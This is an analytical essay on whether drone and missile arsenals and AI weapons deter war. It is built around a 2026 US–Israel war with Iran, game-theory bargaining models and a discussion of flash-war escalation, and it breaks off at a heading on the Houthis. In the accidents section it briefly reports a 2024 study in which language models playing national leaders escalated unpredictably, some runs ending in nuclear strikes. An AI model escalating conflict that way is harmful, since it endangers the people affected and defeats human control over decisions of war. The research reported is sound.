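The 2026 war is the best test so far of whether a large arsenal of drones and missiles can protect a weaker state. Iran had tried to deter an attack with Shahed drones and the largest missile force in the Middle East. It also relied on armed partners such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, which threatened to spread any war across the region, and on a nuclear programme that could have produced a weapon fairly quickly. Iran lost many missiles in a 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, but *The Stunning Failure of Iranian Deterrence* cites US intelligence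 estimates that it had rebuilt its stock to between 2,000 and 2,500 by early 2026.

The United States and Israel attacked anyway on 28 February, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 39 days before the ceasefire of 8 April. In the same period, Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, according to CNAS's *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). Iran could not keep up its early pace. CSIS counts more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, after which drone launches fell by 83 per cent and missile launches by 90 per cent within a week. Together, these figures imply about 500 drones a day in the first four days and about 70 a day for the rest of the campaign.

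Iranian attacks in those weeks killed seven US service members, hit several radars, and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. One drone strike in Kuwait killed six American soldiers, more than any other attack, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

Iran lost far more. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) reports that its conventional navy effectively ceased to exist and its uranium enrichment plants stopped working. Counts of the dead in Iran range from about 3,400 to more than 7,600.

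### Interceptor stocks

Both sides used up weapons they could not replace quickly. The main US ground-based defenses against ballistic missiles are Patriot and the longer-range Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD). According to *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026), a news summary of an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, US forces fired 1,060 to 1,430 Patriot missiles before the ceasefire. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported a lower stock by the end of July, after fighting had resumed. The Iranian figures below come from Shuker and Milburn.

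| | Before the war | Estimate in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot interceptors | About 2,330 | 759 to 827 |
| US THAAD interceptors | 452 | 234 to 278 |
| Iranian missiles | About 2,500 | 1,000 to 1,200 |
| Usable Iranian launchers | About 480 | About 100 |

These are outsiders' estimates, and some conflict. If Iran began with 2,500 missiles and fired 2,200, it should have had only about 300 left. It may have owned or built more than analysts thought. The THAAD figures are also uncertain. The IISS summary puts the starting stock at about 360. Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) cites a CNN report that nearly 80 per cent were gone, but the figures in the table imply a loss of between 38 and 48 per cent.

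Replacing the interceptors will take years. CSIS estimates that about 600 Patriot interceptors are produced a year and that roughly half go to allies. At 300 a year, the United States would need five years to replace the roughly 1,500 it has used. But the manufacturer plans to raise output to 2,000 a year by 2030. The army has received no new THAAD interceptors since August 2023.

Shuker and Milburn are only partly right to describe this as a victory for cheap weapons, in which drones and missiles costing thousands of dollars used up interceptors costing millions. CSIS found that US forces rarely fired Patriots at drones. They instead used guns and air-to-air missiles, some of which cost $1 million each. Ballistic missiles, which are much harder to build than Shaheds, probably caused most of the depletion of Patriot and THAAD stocks.

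The shortage did not stop the American campaign either. In April, CSIS judged that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible course of this war, and that the risk was in the next war. However, *Weapons stockpile shortages impacting military strategy in the Mideast* (Griffin, 2026) reports that by the end of July, military planners were weighing whether they could continue their limited retaliatory strikes. Taiwan may bear some of the consequences, because the interceptors fired over the Gulf are the same types that US forces would need against China. Japan has reportedly learned that its order of 400 Tomahawk missiles may arrive late.

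### The Strait of Hormuz

Iran did better at sea, where it largely closed the Strait of Hormuz within days of the attack. The strait is only 21 miles wide, and in peacetime about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas passes through it. A few strikes and the threat of more were enough to make war-risk insurance collapse, which left hundreds of ships stranded in the Gulf.

Bremer and Grieco argue that the United States won a war of destruction high above Iran but lost a war of disruption near the surface. The United States moved its carriers, stealth fighters and tanker aircraft back to Israel, Jordan and the Arabian Sea because of the threat of Iranian strikes. From there they could still bomb targets across Iran, but they could not guard a strait where a drone can reach a ship within minutes.

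The CSIS analysis *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* gives a different impression. Park finds that Iranian attacks were "unable to diminish" US and allied operations. The two accounts are compatible if Park is referring mainly to the air campaign, because American aircraft kept flying even though the strait was unsafe for tankers.

The ceasefire did not settle who controlled the strait:

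- *April to June:* on 12 April President Trump announced that the US Navy would blockade ships using the strait. A plan to escort merchant vessels, Project Freedom, started in May and soon stopped. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) gives Trump's explanation, which was progress in the talks. Shuker and Milburn blame Saudi Arabia's refusal to let the United States use its bases or airspace.
- *June and July:* the two governments signed a preliminary deal on 18 June. A week later an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship on a route that bypassed Iran's control, and the United States bombed Iranian missile, drone and radar sites the next day. Newsday's *The US and Iran have blown past red lines* (2026) describes how each reply led to a larger one. Trump declared the ceasefire over on 8 July, and the United States restored the blockade, which it had lifted under the deal, a week later.
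- *August:* the period set aside for negotiating a final agreement ran out on the 17th, with the strait still largely shut.
- *November and December:* fighting reached its highest level since the summer. Iranian drones and missiles hit at least 15 merchant ships in about two weeks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer*.

By early December, neither side fully controlled the Strait of Hormuz. The US military claimed to have protected more than 4,000 merchant ships passing through it in recent months, and to have turned back 163 ships under its blockade. It was shooting down about a dozen Iranian drones a day. It had also lost 69 of its own drones since February, including about a quarter of its Reapers, which cost more than $20 million each. Iranian officials admitted privately that they lacked the means to attack American warships and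 did not want to return to full-scale war, according to a New York Times report cited in International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

Nine months of bombing had not disarmed Iran, which is some evidence that a drone force can survive an attack and go on retaliating. But drones did not close the strait alone. Iran also used missiles, small boats and sea mines, and mines set at least two tankers on fire in the first days of December. Iran also had the advantage of geography, since few other weak states sit beside a waterway on which so much of the world economy depends.

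### Why Iran's arsenal did not prevent the attack

Asadian's explanation is that Iran's enemies came to believe they could intercept or contain its retaliation. The record supported this belief. In the war of June 2025, Iran fired about 500 missiles at Israel, and Israeli forces reported that only 31 landed in populated areas. Hezbollah had lost much of its leadership, and the fall of Syria's government in December 2024 had cut an important supply route to it. In the deterrence condition, the attackers' estimate of R, the harm from retaliation, had dropped.

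The value of waiting, S, may have dropped too. A Hoover Institution essay defends the war by arguing that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which its missiles and drones would make an attack on its nuclear programme too dangerous. *The Stunning Failure of Iranian Deterrence* reports that Israel tracked Iran's restocking and seems to have persuaded Washington, around the end of 2025, that it justified new strikes. If so, Iran's deterrent helped to cause the war, because it was growing but not yet large enough to prevent an attack.

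A serious problem for the porcupine argument is that announcing a huge drone programme gives a country's enemy a reason to attack before the programme is complete. The danger should be smaller for drones that can only defend a beach than for missiles that protect a nuclear programme, but that difference might not matter to a Chinese government determined to take Taiwan.

The Greek research institute ELIAMEP (2026) argues instead that Iran's doctrine failed because it assumed a rational, "rule-following" adversary. This explanation is less convincing, because a government that expected weak retaliation, and expected its own position to worsen with time, could rationally choose to attack. Relying on a deterrent that works only against enemies who follow rules would also be risky for any state.

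Some of the most damaging retaliation seems to have surprised Washington. According to Shuker and Milburn, two officials familiar with the planning said the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. The US military had for decades regarded a closure as the main risk of such a war, but this apparently had little influence on the decision.

### Failing to deter and denying victory

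Whether weapons deter an attack depends on what the attacker expects them to do before the war starts. The attacker may overestimate or underestimate their actual effect on the outcome.

| | The attacker expects the defence to work | The attacker expects it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The defence would work | No war | A war in which the attacker falls short |
| The defence would fail | No war, because the bluff holds | Defeat for the defender |

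Iran belongs mostly at the top right. Its attackers achieved less than they had hoped. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) said the war had not brought regime change and showed little sign of doing so. Trump demanded unconditional surrender in March but signed a preliminary deal in June. CNAS concluded that month that the United States had not achieved its objectives.

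Kinzer, in *Drones are blowing up old assumptions about US foreign policy*, sees this as proof that superior force no longer guarantees victory and that Iran could win simply by surviving. But survival is a weak measure of victory for a state that has lost its leader, its navy and thousands of its people. The attackers also achieved some of their narrower aims, stopping enrichment and destroying most of Iran's missile launchers. Shuker and Milburn judged in July that the war had ended on Iran's terms, but the fighting had already resumed, and the American blockade now restricts Iran's own exports.

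It is also hard to tell how much of the shortfall was due to drones and missiles. Iran's forces had designed their decentralised command to survive the loss of leaders. The United States never sent an army to take Tehran, and bombing alone rarely brings down a government. The arsenal's clearest effect was to raise the economic cost of continuing the attack, through its effect on the strait and its threat to Gulf oil. It probably limited what the attack achieved, but a similar arsenal might do less for a country that an enemy could invade by land.

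In one of the top two boxes of the table, the people of the defending country live in peace, while in the other they endure months of bombing, though their side avoids defeat. A government that buys drones to deny an attacker victory should not assume that they will also prevent a war.

A failed attack may still deter the next one, because the attacker has learned from it. Asadian describes Iran's use of the strait as an attempt to build a new deterrent that spreads the cost of an attack across the world economy. He distinguishes this from *compellence*, which means forcing an opponent to stop something it is already doing. Closing the strait to end the bombing is compellence, whereas keeping the ability to close it again is a way to deter future attacks.

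The strategy could become harder to sustain, because Iran's own trade uses the same water and every closure gives the Gulf states another reason to build pipelines around it. The early results are mixed. The United States resumed bombing in July even though it knew exactly what Iran could do to shipping, but by December it had not returned to bombing on the spring's scale.

### The wars that did not happen

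People who judge deterrence by looking at wars will underrate it, because when deterrence succeeds there is no war to examine. This is a *selection problem*, meaning that the cases that are easy to see are not typical of all cases.

Suppose 100 governments each have a quarrel with a neighbour that owns many drones. Eighty do not attack. The other 20 do, mostly because they have some reason to think the drones will fail, and 15 of them win. A study of the wars alone would find that drones saved the defender in only 5 cases out of 20, even though the defender escaped defeat in 85 of the 100 quarrels.

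It is just as easy to overestimate deterrence by counting every peaceful government as deterred. If 70 of the 80 peaceful governments never wanted to attack, the drones prevented at most 10 wars. Governments seldom publish the plans they drop, so it is hard to tell how many would otherwise have attacked.

Iran's history shows how hard it is to tell whether deterrence has worked. *The Stunning Failure of Iranian Deterrence* says that the country's strategy "worked for a time", and no enemy launched a large open attack on its territory for many years before October 2024. In the 2010s Israel delayed the nuclear programme through sabotage and assassination, while the United States negotiated. Fear of Iranian missiles may have ruled out anything bigger, or both governments may have preferred less demanding methods.

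Decisions made during a war can be better evidence, because reporters and officials often record them. In March, Trump threatened to hit Iran's energy infrastructure and then postponed the attack twice. Fear of strikes on Gulf oil sites could explain the delays, but so could the peace plan Washington was sending to Tehran at the time.

According to Shuker and Milburn, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia closed their airspace to US military aircraft after Iran struck an oil terminal in the United Arab Emirates, because they feared similar attacks. Saudi Arabia also said it lacked confidence in American strategy, so fear was not its only motive. Still, deterrence by punishment seems to have worked on states that might have helped the attackers, though it had failed against the attackers themselves.

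Taiwan provides no evidence yet that drones deter invasion. China had not invaded even before either side had many drones, so another year of peace would be weak evidence that drones are preventing an invasion.

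## Whether evenly matched and widely armed states fight less

Iran's arsenal did not prevent an attack, but Iran was much weaker than the countries that attacked it. Optimists about the spread of military AI have a different world in mind, one in which most states own enough cheap, accurate weapons to make any war between them expensive. Their argument has five premises:

1. Most states can get the weapons.
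2. The weapons make attacking costly.
3. Rivals can see this before they start a war.
4. Nobody gains much by striking first.
5. Leaders keep control of the weapons.

The first two hold fairly well for small drones, which nearly any government can buy or build and which have inflicted heavy losses on forces trying to take ground in Ukraine. But those two are not enough to keep the peace. A government that cannot tell how heavy its losses would be may attack anyway, and one that could cripple its rival by surprise has a reason to attack soon.

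### Parity and war

Many balance-of-power theorists expect evenly matched states to fight less, because a state that cannot count on winning has little reason to attack. A. F. K. Organski reached the opposite conclusion in his 1958 book, which founded power transition theory. He argued that when one state is clearly stronger, the weaker one does not dare to attack and the stronger one can usually get its way without fighting. He expected war to become more likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up, with the weaker side as the aggressor.

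Organski wrote about the world's leading powers. Douglas Lemke later extended the theory to regions, each with its own dominant state, which makes it relevant to middle-sized countries with drones. Xinru Ma and David Kang object that the theory is based almost entirely on European cases from after the 1820s, so it may describe only European history.

The statistical evidence leans towards Organski but is not conclusive. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was more likely when neither state was overwhelmingly stronger, though sharing a border mattered more. *Gravitating toward War* (Hegre 2008) also finds that unequal pairs seem less prone to conflict. But power itself raises the risk, so conflict becomes more likely when one country grows stronger and the other does not. *Power, Parity, and Place*, a 2025 journal article, reports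 that scholars still disagree about whether parity or preponderance is more dangerous.

Drones that made a small state about as strong as its neighbour would increase its power and bring the two closer to parity, and past data link both changes to more conflict. Arms races are also linked to war. In a 1997 analysis of disputes involving major states, Susan Sample found that 14 of the 53 disputes with an arms race led to war (26 per cent), compared with 17 of the 204 without one (8 per cent). But governments that expect a war also arm for it, so an arms race may be a symptom of a dangerous quarrel rather than its cause.

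The measures of strength used in these studies may also be poor. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the standard measure, the capability ratio, is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes end. This may be partly because states avoid disputes they are sure to lose, which leaves mostly uncertain ones to study. Either way, two states that look equal in the data may not have been equal in a fight.

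### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight instead of settling. War is costly, so both sides would be better off agreeing in advance to roughly the division that fighting would produce.

In his example, two states bargain over $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 20 = $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If one instead has an 80 per cent chance, it expects 80 − 20 = $60 from war and the other expects nothing, so both prefer any split that gives the stronger side between $60 and $100. In both cases the range of acceptable deals is $40 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs. Parity therefore neither causes nor prevents war in this model, and peace depends on whether the two sides can find a deal and trust each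 other to keep it.

Fearon identifies two main obstacles. The first is *private information*. Each government knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has reasons to lie about them. The second is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal exists but one side would have an incentive to break it later and no authority could stop it. He finds a third explanation, disputes over things that can't be divided, less convincing because governments can usually offer something else in exchange.

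The model shows how much misjudgement a costly war can absorb. If both states in the example think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each demands at least $50, and only one split is left. If both think they have an 80 per cent chance, each demands $60 and there is no deal. In general, no deal remains when

p + r − 1 > cost to A + cost to B,

where p and r are the two sides' estimates of their own chances and the costs are shares of the prize. If drones raised each side's cost from $20 to $30, two states that each expected to win with 80 per cent certainty could still agree on an even split. The optimist's second premise, that the weapons make attack costly, therefore does help to keep the peace. A large enough disagreement can still cancel the benefit.

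In a talk about Anduril's weapons, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, Palmer Luckey claims that countries go to war only when they "disagree as to who the victor will be". His example is Vladimir Putin, who invaded Ukraine because he believed he could win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had made the milder claim that wars usually begin with a disagreement about relative strength.

Fearon's analysis gives some support to Blainey's version, but Luckey's "only" goes too far, because making strength visible would remove just one of several causes of war. Two governments can agree on who would win and still misjudge how much the other is willing to suffer. A state may also attack because it agrees with its rival that the balance is about to shift. Some small states fight wars they expect to lose to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue, and Fearon suggests Finland's resistance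 to the Soviet Union as an example.

### Whether strength in software can be shown

Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war. Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to nearly 150 per cent. Japan knew more because it had better spies and understood how a decade of reform had changed its largely untested army. According to Fearon, Japan could not simply tell the Russians what it knew, because they would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

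This difficulty is greater with AI weapons, because showing what they can do also helps an enemy counter them. Updates can also change how the weapons perform, so a test in March may be a poor guide to how the same drones will perform in June.

Stockpiles are easier to estimate than software, because satellites can photograph factories and trade records can show imports of motors and batteries. But published figures for Ukraine's drone output differ by millions, and outsiders' counts of Iran's missiles were inconsistent.

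According to Fearon, a show of strength or determination is convincing only if a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to make it. Stationing 10,000 soldiers in an ally's country passes this test because the government that sent them would find it hard to ignore their deaths. Sending 10,000 drones worth $500 each costs $5 million and puts almost nobody at risk. The drones' low price lets small states arm themselves, but it also makes buying them a poor sign that those states, or their allies, will fight.

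The surest way to show that such weapons work is to have used them. Any future attacker can learn a good deal about Ukraine's drone crews from four years of combat, much of it on video. Exercises with foreign officers present can provide some of the same evidence, as when Ukrainian drone units defeated NATO armour in one. A country that has been at peace for decades and has just bought its first 100,000 drones has much less evidence to offer. The optimist's third premise is therefore most plausible for states that have already been at war.

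Leaders may also fail to learn from what they do see. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own military chances because the other side refused to back down. AI might help. Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a new measure of relative power from the same data as the capability ratio, and it predicted the outcomes of disputes about ten times better than the ratio did. Two governments with good forecasting tools might agree more often about who would win, but each would still be using secret information that the other lacked.

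### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for the argument that spreading a weapon makes war less likely. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that deterrence works as long as leaders care about costs, even if they are not especially clever. Nuclear war would be so terrible, he reasoned, that even a small chance of retaliation should stop an attack. He concluded that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was "more to be welcomed than feared".

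In *Kenneth Waltz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon lists Waltz's main propositions about the spread of nuclear weapons. Waltz argued that weak nuclear states have even better reasons than strong ones to avoid fighting, and that the countries where political control is hardest to maintain are the least likely to start a nuclear programme. He preferred the weapons to spread slowly rather than rapidly, and he did not expect them to spread faster than their new owners could adjust.

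The political scientist Scott Sagan replied from organisation theory. In Sagan's half of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a published debate with Waltz, governments mostly intend to act rationally, but they have to act through armed forces that follow fixed routines and protect their own interests. The danger is greater where officers run the government, or where rulers fear a coup and promote officers for loyalty instead of skill. Sagan names three requirements for stable nuclear deterrence:

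- No state starts a preventive war while its rival is still building its weapons.
- Both sides have forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate.
- Nobody uses the weapons by accident or without authority.

Krepon calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time.

Waltz's reasoning does not apply easily to drones, because a government can tolerate a few of them getting through its defenses. Drones have also spread much faster than nuclear weapons, which only nine states have after eight decades. Even if Waltz is right about nuclear weapons, AI weapons would need a separate argument. Sagan's requirements are more useful here, because one can ask whether a drone force meets each of them.

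### Preventive war while the weapons spread

Waltz thought preventive attacks on nuclear programmes were unlikely. He argued that before a rival has a bomb, an attacker can strike without fear of nuclear retaliation, but it must then keep attacking or occupy the country. Once the rival has even a few bombs, attacking is too dangerous. Sagan replied that military officers are more open than civilians to "better now than later" thinking, because they are trained to focus on defeating the enemy, like plans that let them take the initiative, and tend to leave postwar problems to politicians.

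Fearon shows that such a war can also be rational, because a rising state cannot promise to behave modestly once it is strong. Suppose state A has a probability p₁ of winning a war this year and a higher probability, p₂, from next year on. State B values next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's, and a war would cost it c, measured in years' worth of whatever the two states are disputing. If the winner keeps the prize for good, B does better to attack now when

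δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)².

With δ at 0.9 and p₁ at 30 per cent, the left side is slightly negative if A's chance rises to 33 per cent. B then stays at peace, since A can buy it off with concessions this year. If A's chance rises to 35 per cent, B attacks unless a war would cost it at least one and a half years' worth of the whole prize. B attacks because it fears the peace terms that a stronger A will demand, even if it does not expect an invasion.

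A neighbour with a rapidly growing drone industry could cause a shift of this size within a few years. Waltz's reply still has some force, because drone makers can spread their work over many small workshops, which an attacker would have to keep bombing. But a drone programme never reaches the point, as a nuclear programme does, at which attacking it becomes too dangerous, so the temptation to attack could last as long as the build-up.

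Leads in drone software change hands often, which supports the optimist's case. A government that falls behind this year can hope to catch up next year, so it may prefer to wait. That hope would be weaker against a state that seemed about to gain a permanent lead in AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to that case.

### Forces that survive a first strike

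Drones meet Sagan's second requirement better than most weapons, because their owner can scatter and hide them. But a large drone force needs data centres, satellite ground stations and headquarters to be effective, and these are harder to hide. They are in known places, and an army that depends on them could lose much of its strength in an hour to an attack on them. Cheap drones can also destroy an enemy's expensive weapons before they leave the ground.

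Ukraine did this on 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web. Its security service hid short-range drones in cargo trucks, parked the trucks near Russian bomber bases and launched the drones remotely over Russia's mobile phone network. War on the Rocks points out that placing the drones in advance let Ukraine use short-range weapons in place of long-range missiles, against targets across five time zones. The drones used ArduPilot, an ordinary autopilot program.

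Ukraine claimed that the raid used 117 drones, damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, and caused up to $7 billion in damage, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely number destroyed at about a dozen: seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, adds at least one A-50 radar aircraft. Even the lower count is a serious loss for Russia, which no longer makes either type of bomber and builds only about one strategic bomber of any kind a year.

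The raid counts against the optimist's fourth premise, because a surprise attack by cheap drones destroyed aircraft that will take many years to replace. But Ukraine was already at war. A government deciding whether to start a war would have to consider what its enemy could still do after the attack, and Russia could still do almost everything it could before. According to Starchak, bombers make up only 12 to 13 per cent of its nuclear delivery systems. Russian negligence also helped the raid succeed. Only four Russian airfields were suitable as permanent bases for the heaviest bombers, and the aircraft were parked close together in the open. A few days before the raid, Russia's defence minister had looked at a model of a new bomber shelter, but it was a half-open fabric hangar that would not have stopped the drones.

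Russia had long warned that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* stresses that this did not stop Ukraine from attacking Russian bombers with drones. Starchak concludes that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war, partly because Russia had itself turned the bombers into launchers for conventional missiles. One case is weak evidence for such a general rule, and in this case Russia knew who had attacked it and still had most of its nuclear forces. Starchak also asks how a government would identify the attacker if nobody claimed responsibility, which becomes harder as more states own the same drones.

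### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A state that doesn't want a war might still strike first because it fears that its rival is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In the Schelling (1980) version, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

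Schelling tests whether this fear can grow by itself between two rational players. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Suppose the rival has a 20 per cent chance of attacking for no good reason. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and striking first is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so waiting is better. The rival can do the same calculation and also waits, so their fear of each other's fear does not make an attack more likely.

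If the chance of an irrational attack is 60 per cent, waiting is worth 0.1 and striking is worth 0.2, so both players attack. Let h be the value of a successful surprise attack and −h the harm of suffering one. A player should wait as long as the chance of an irrational attack is below 1 − h, and switch abruptly to attacking once it is higher. In the example the limit is 50 per cent. If new weapons raised h to 0.9, the limit would fall to 10 per cent, and the 20 per cent risk that both players had tolerated would be enough to start a war.

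AI weapons could raise h, as when drones are hidden in trucks outside an airbase, or lower it, as when drones are scattered among thousands of sheds. A country can therefore make its region safer by spreading out its forces so that its neighbours have fewer concentrated targets to strike, even if it buys no more weapons.

First-strike advantages also shrink the range of peaceful deals in Fearon's model. Suppose each of the two states bargaining over $100 would win 70 per cent of the time if it attacked first and 30 per cent if it attacked second. Each could expect $50 from a surprise attack ($70 minus the $20 cost of fighting), so only an even split would keep both at peace. With any larger advantage, no split would. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same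 weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that such advantages make other causes of war harder to manage.

### Accidents and machine-speed escalation

Schelling did find one way that each side's fear of attack could increase the other's. Warning systems can miss a real attack or report a false one, and a country that reduces the first error usually increases the second. A frightened government makes its system more sensitive, which raises the chance that it will retaliate against an attack that never happened. Its rival then has a reason to make its own system more sensitive too. Fearon notes that the political scientist Robert Powell later rejected the idea of such a spiral between rational adversaries.

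Schelling saw that an agreement to relax the systems would be hard to enforce, because neither side can observe the instructions the other has given its operators. With AI, the instruction may be a single number, such as how certain the software must be before it treats an object as hostile. A government could lower that number from 95 to 80 per cent overnight, and satellites would not detect the change. Schelling suggested that the richer side might even pay to improve its rival's warning system, since a false alarm harms both.

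Paul Scharre has used the term *flash war* for a conflict in which two sides' machines react to each other faster than people can stop them. He compares it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes, partly because automated trading programs were responding to one another, and soon recovered most of the loss. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too fast, but no equivalent body could halt a battle between two enemies.

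A flash war might begin when a patrol drone strays across a border and the neighbour's air defence mistakes it for an attack and shoots it down. Software on the drone's side then identifies the launcher and sends drones to destroy it. If both governments have authorised their systems to return fire, dozens of machines could be fighting before an officer on either side has read the first report.

No such war has happened, so the evidence is indirect:

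- *Automated air defence:* in the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and killed three airmen. The crews had little time to question the computer.
- *War games:* in a RAND game published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.
- *Language models:* in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are now years out of date.

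A person with a few minutes to think can catch a false alarm. In 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would be much larger, so he reported the warning as false.

The usual reply is that armed forces are cautious. Commanders want weapons that do what they order, and they have little use for one that might attack friendly aircraft or start a war. For example, an American warship captain put off an AI update while facing Houthi attacks.

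This reply is strongest for rich armies at peace. Ukraine now rushes new drones through approval, and even the Pentagon has cut its testing staff. The reply also requires every army that owns the weapons to be cautious, including those that promote officers mainly for loyalty. For nuclear weapons, Sagan advised keeping arsenals small and storing the components separately. Few armies would do that with drones, because their value in a surprise attack depends on having many of them ready.

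Distance also slows escalation. A Shahed drone needs hours to reach a distant city, which gives leaders time to telephone one another. A clash between machines becomes a war only if somebody decides to send the next wave. A brief and very destructive border fight still seems plausible between two states that let their systems return fire. It would be most dangerous if the machines hit something vital, such as a missile-warning radar, and left leaders only minutes to decide what the strike meant.

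### How pairs of rivals multiply

Even a small risk of an accidental clash between any two states adds up as more states acquire AI weapons. A group of n states contains n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so the nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and fifty states with AI weapons would form 1,225. Purely for illustration, the table gives each pair a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accidental clash each year.

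| Armed states | Pairs | Chance of at least one clash in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 3.5 per cent |
| 20 | 190 | 17 per cent |
| 50 | 1,225 | 71 per cent |

To keep the total risk where it was with nine states, the risk for each pair would have to fall to about one thirty-fourth of its former level.

This exaggerates the danger, because most pairs of countries have no quarrel and cannot reach each other. Bremer found that sharing a border was the most important condition for war. If each of the 50 states had four real rivals, there would be 100 dangerous pairs, and the yearly chance of a clash would be about 10 per cent. Those pairs could already fight before they had AI weapons, so the spread of the weapons adds to the risk only if it makes existing rivalries more dangerous or brings new rivals within range, as long-range drones can.

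Having more rivals also makes strength harder to judge. A country that arms against one neighbour alarms the others, who must guess which border its drones are for.

### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

Luckey promises that Anduril's software will let the United States deploy "millions of weapons without risking millions of lives". Critics of autonomous weapons see a danger in this, because the prospect of dead soldiers is one of the main reasons governments avoid war. Fearon's model leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the burden, but he considers such cases very important.

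Fearon's model can still show the effect. Suppose the two states bargaining over $100 are evenly matched, and robots cut one side's cost of war from $20 to $5. That side now expects $45 from fighting instead of $30, and the range of acceptable deals narrows from $40 to $25. The other side can still avoid war by conceding more, but there is less room for misjudgement. Fearon also shows that a state unsure how much its rival will concede will demand enough to create some risk of war, provided its own costs of war are not too high.

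Losing machines instead of people can also make it easier for a state to avoid escalating. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then cancelled it, explaining that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it harder to give that reason if a crew had died. But in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States has lost dozens of drones and kept fighting, which it would probably have found much harder to do after losing as many crews.

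Putting fewer soldiers at risk therefore seems more likely to encourage raids, patrols and bombing campaigns than invasions, which still need soldiers to hold territory. The incentive to use force is strongest for a rich state whose own cities are out of its enemy's reach. If its enemies acquire long-range drones, that state again faces some risk of casualties, though they may be civilians at home instead of soldiers.

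## Armed groups and the limits of deterrence

Balance-of-power theory is about states. A state has cities, ports and factories that an enemy can threaten, and a government that can make a deal and mostly enforce it. A terrorist cell or a drug cartel may have none of these. Even if drones make neighbouring states more careful with one another, they may not have the same effect on armed groups.

### What deterrence needs from an armed group

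Deterrence by punishment works only if the defender can find out who attacked and the attacker has something it fears losing. The attacker's leaders must also be able to hold their fighters back, because otherwise the group cannot heed a threat or keep a bargain.

In the earlier example of deterrence by punishment, the attacker expected to gain 50 from a war, but a 30 per cent chance of retaliation worth 200 in harm cut this to 50 − 60 = −10. If the defender has only an even chance of learning who the attacker was, the chance of retaliation falls to 15 per cent, the expected result rises to 50 − 30 = 20, and the attack goes ahead. If the defender knows who attacked but the group has only 50 to lose, the chance of retaliation is still 30 per cent, but the expected result is 50 − 15 = 35.

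Deterrence by denial avoids these problems, because an interceptor can stop a drone no matter who sent it. But a government cannot guard every crowd and power station. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) attributes the 30-hour closure of London's Gatwick airport in December 2018 to two drones. Police never found out who was responsible, so there was nobody to punish.

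The Houthis are an Iranian-backed movement that rules Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and much of the country's north. They have ports, an airport and leaders who negotiate. If threats can deter any armed group, they should deter the Houthis.

### The Houthi campaign against shipping

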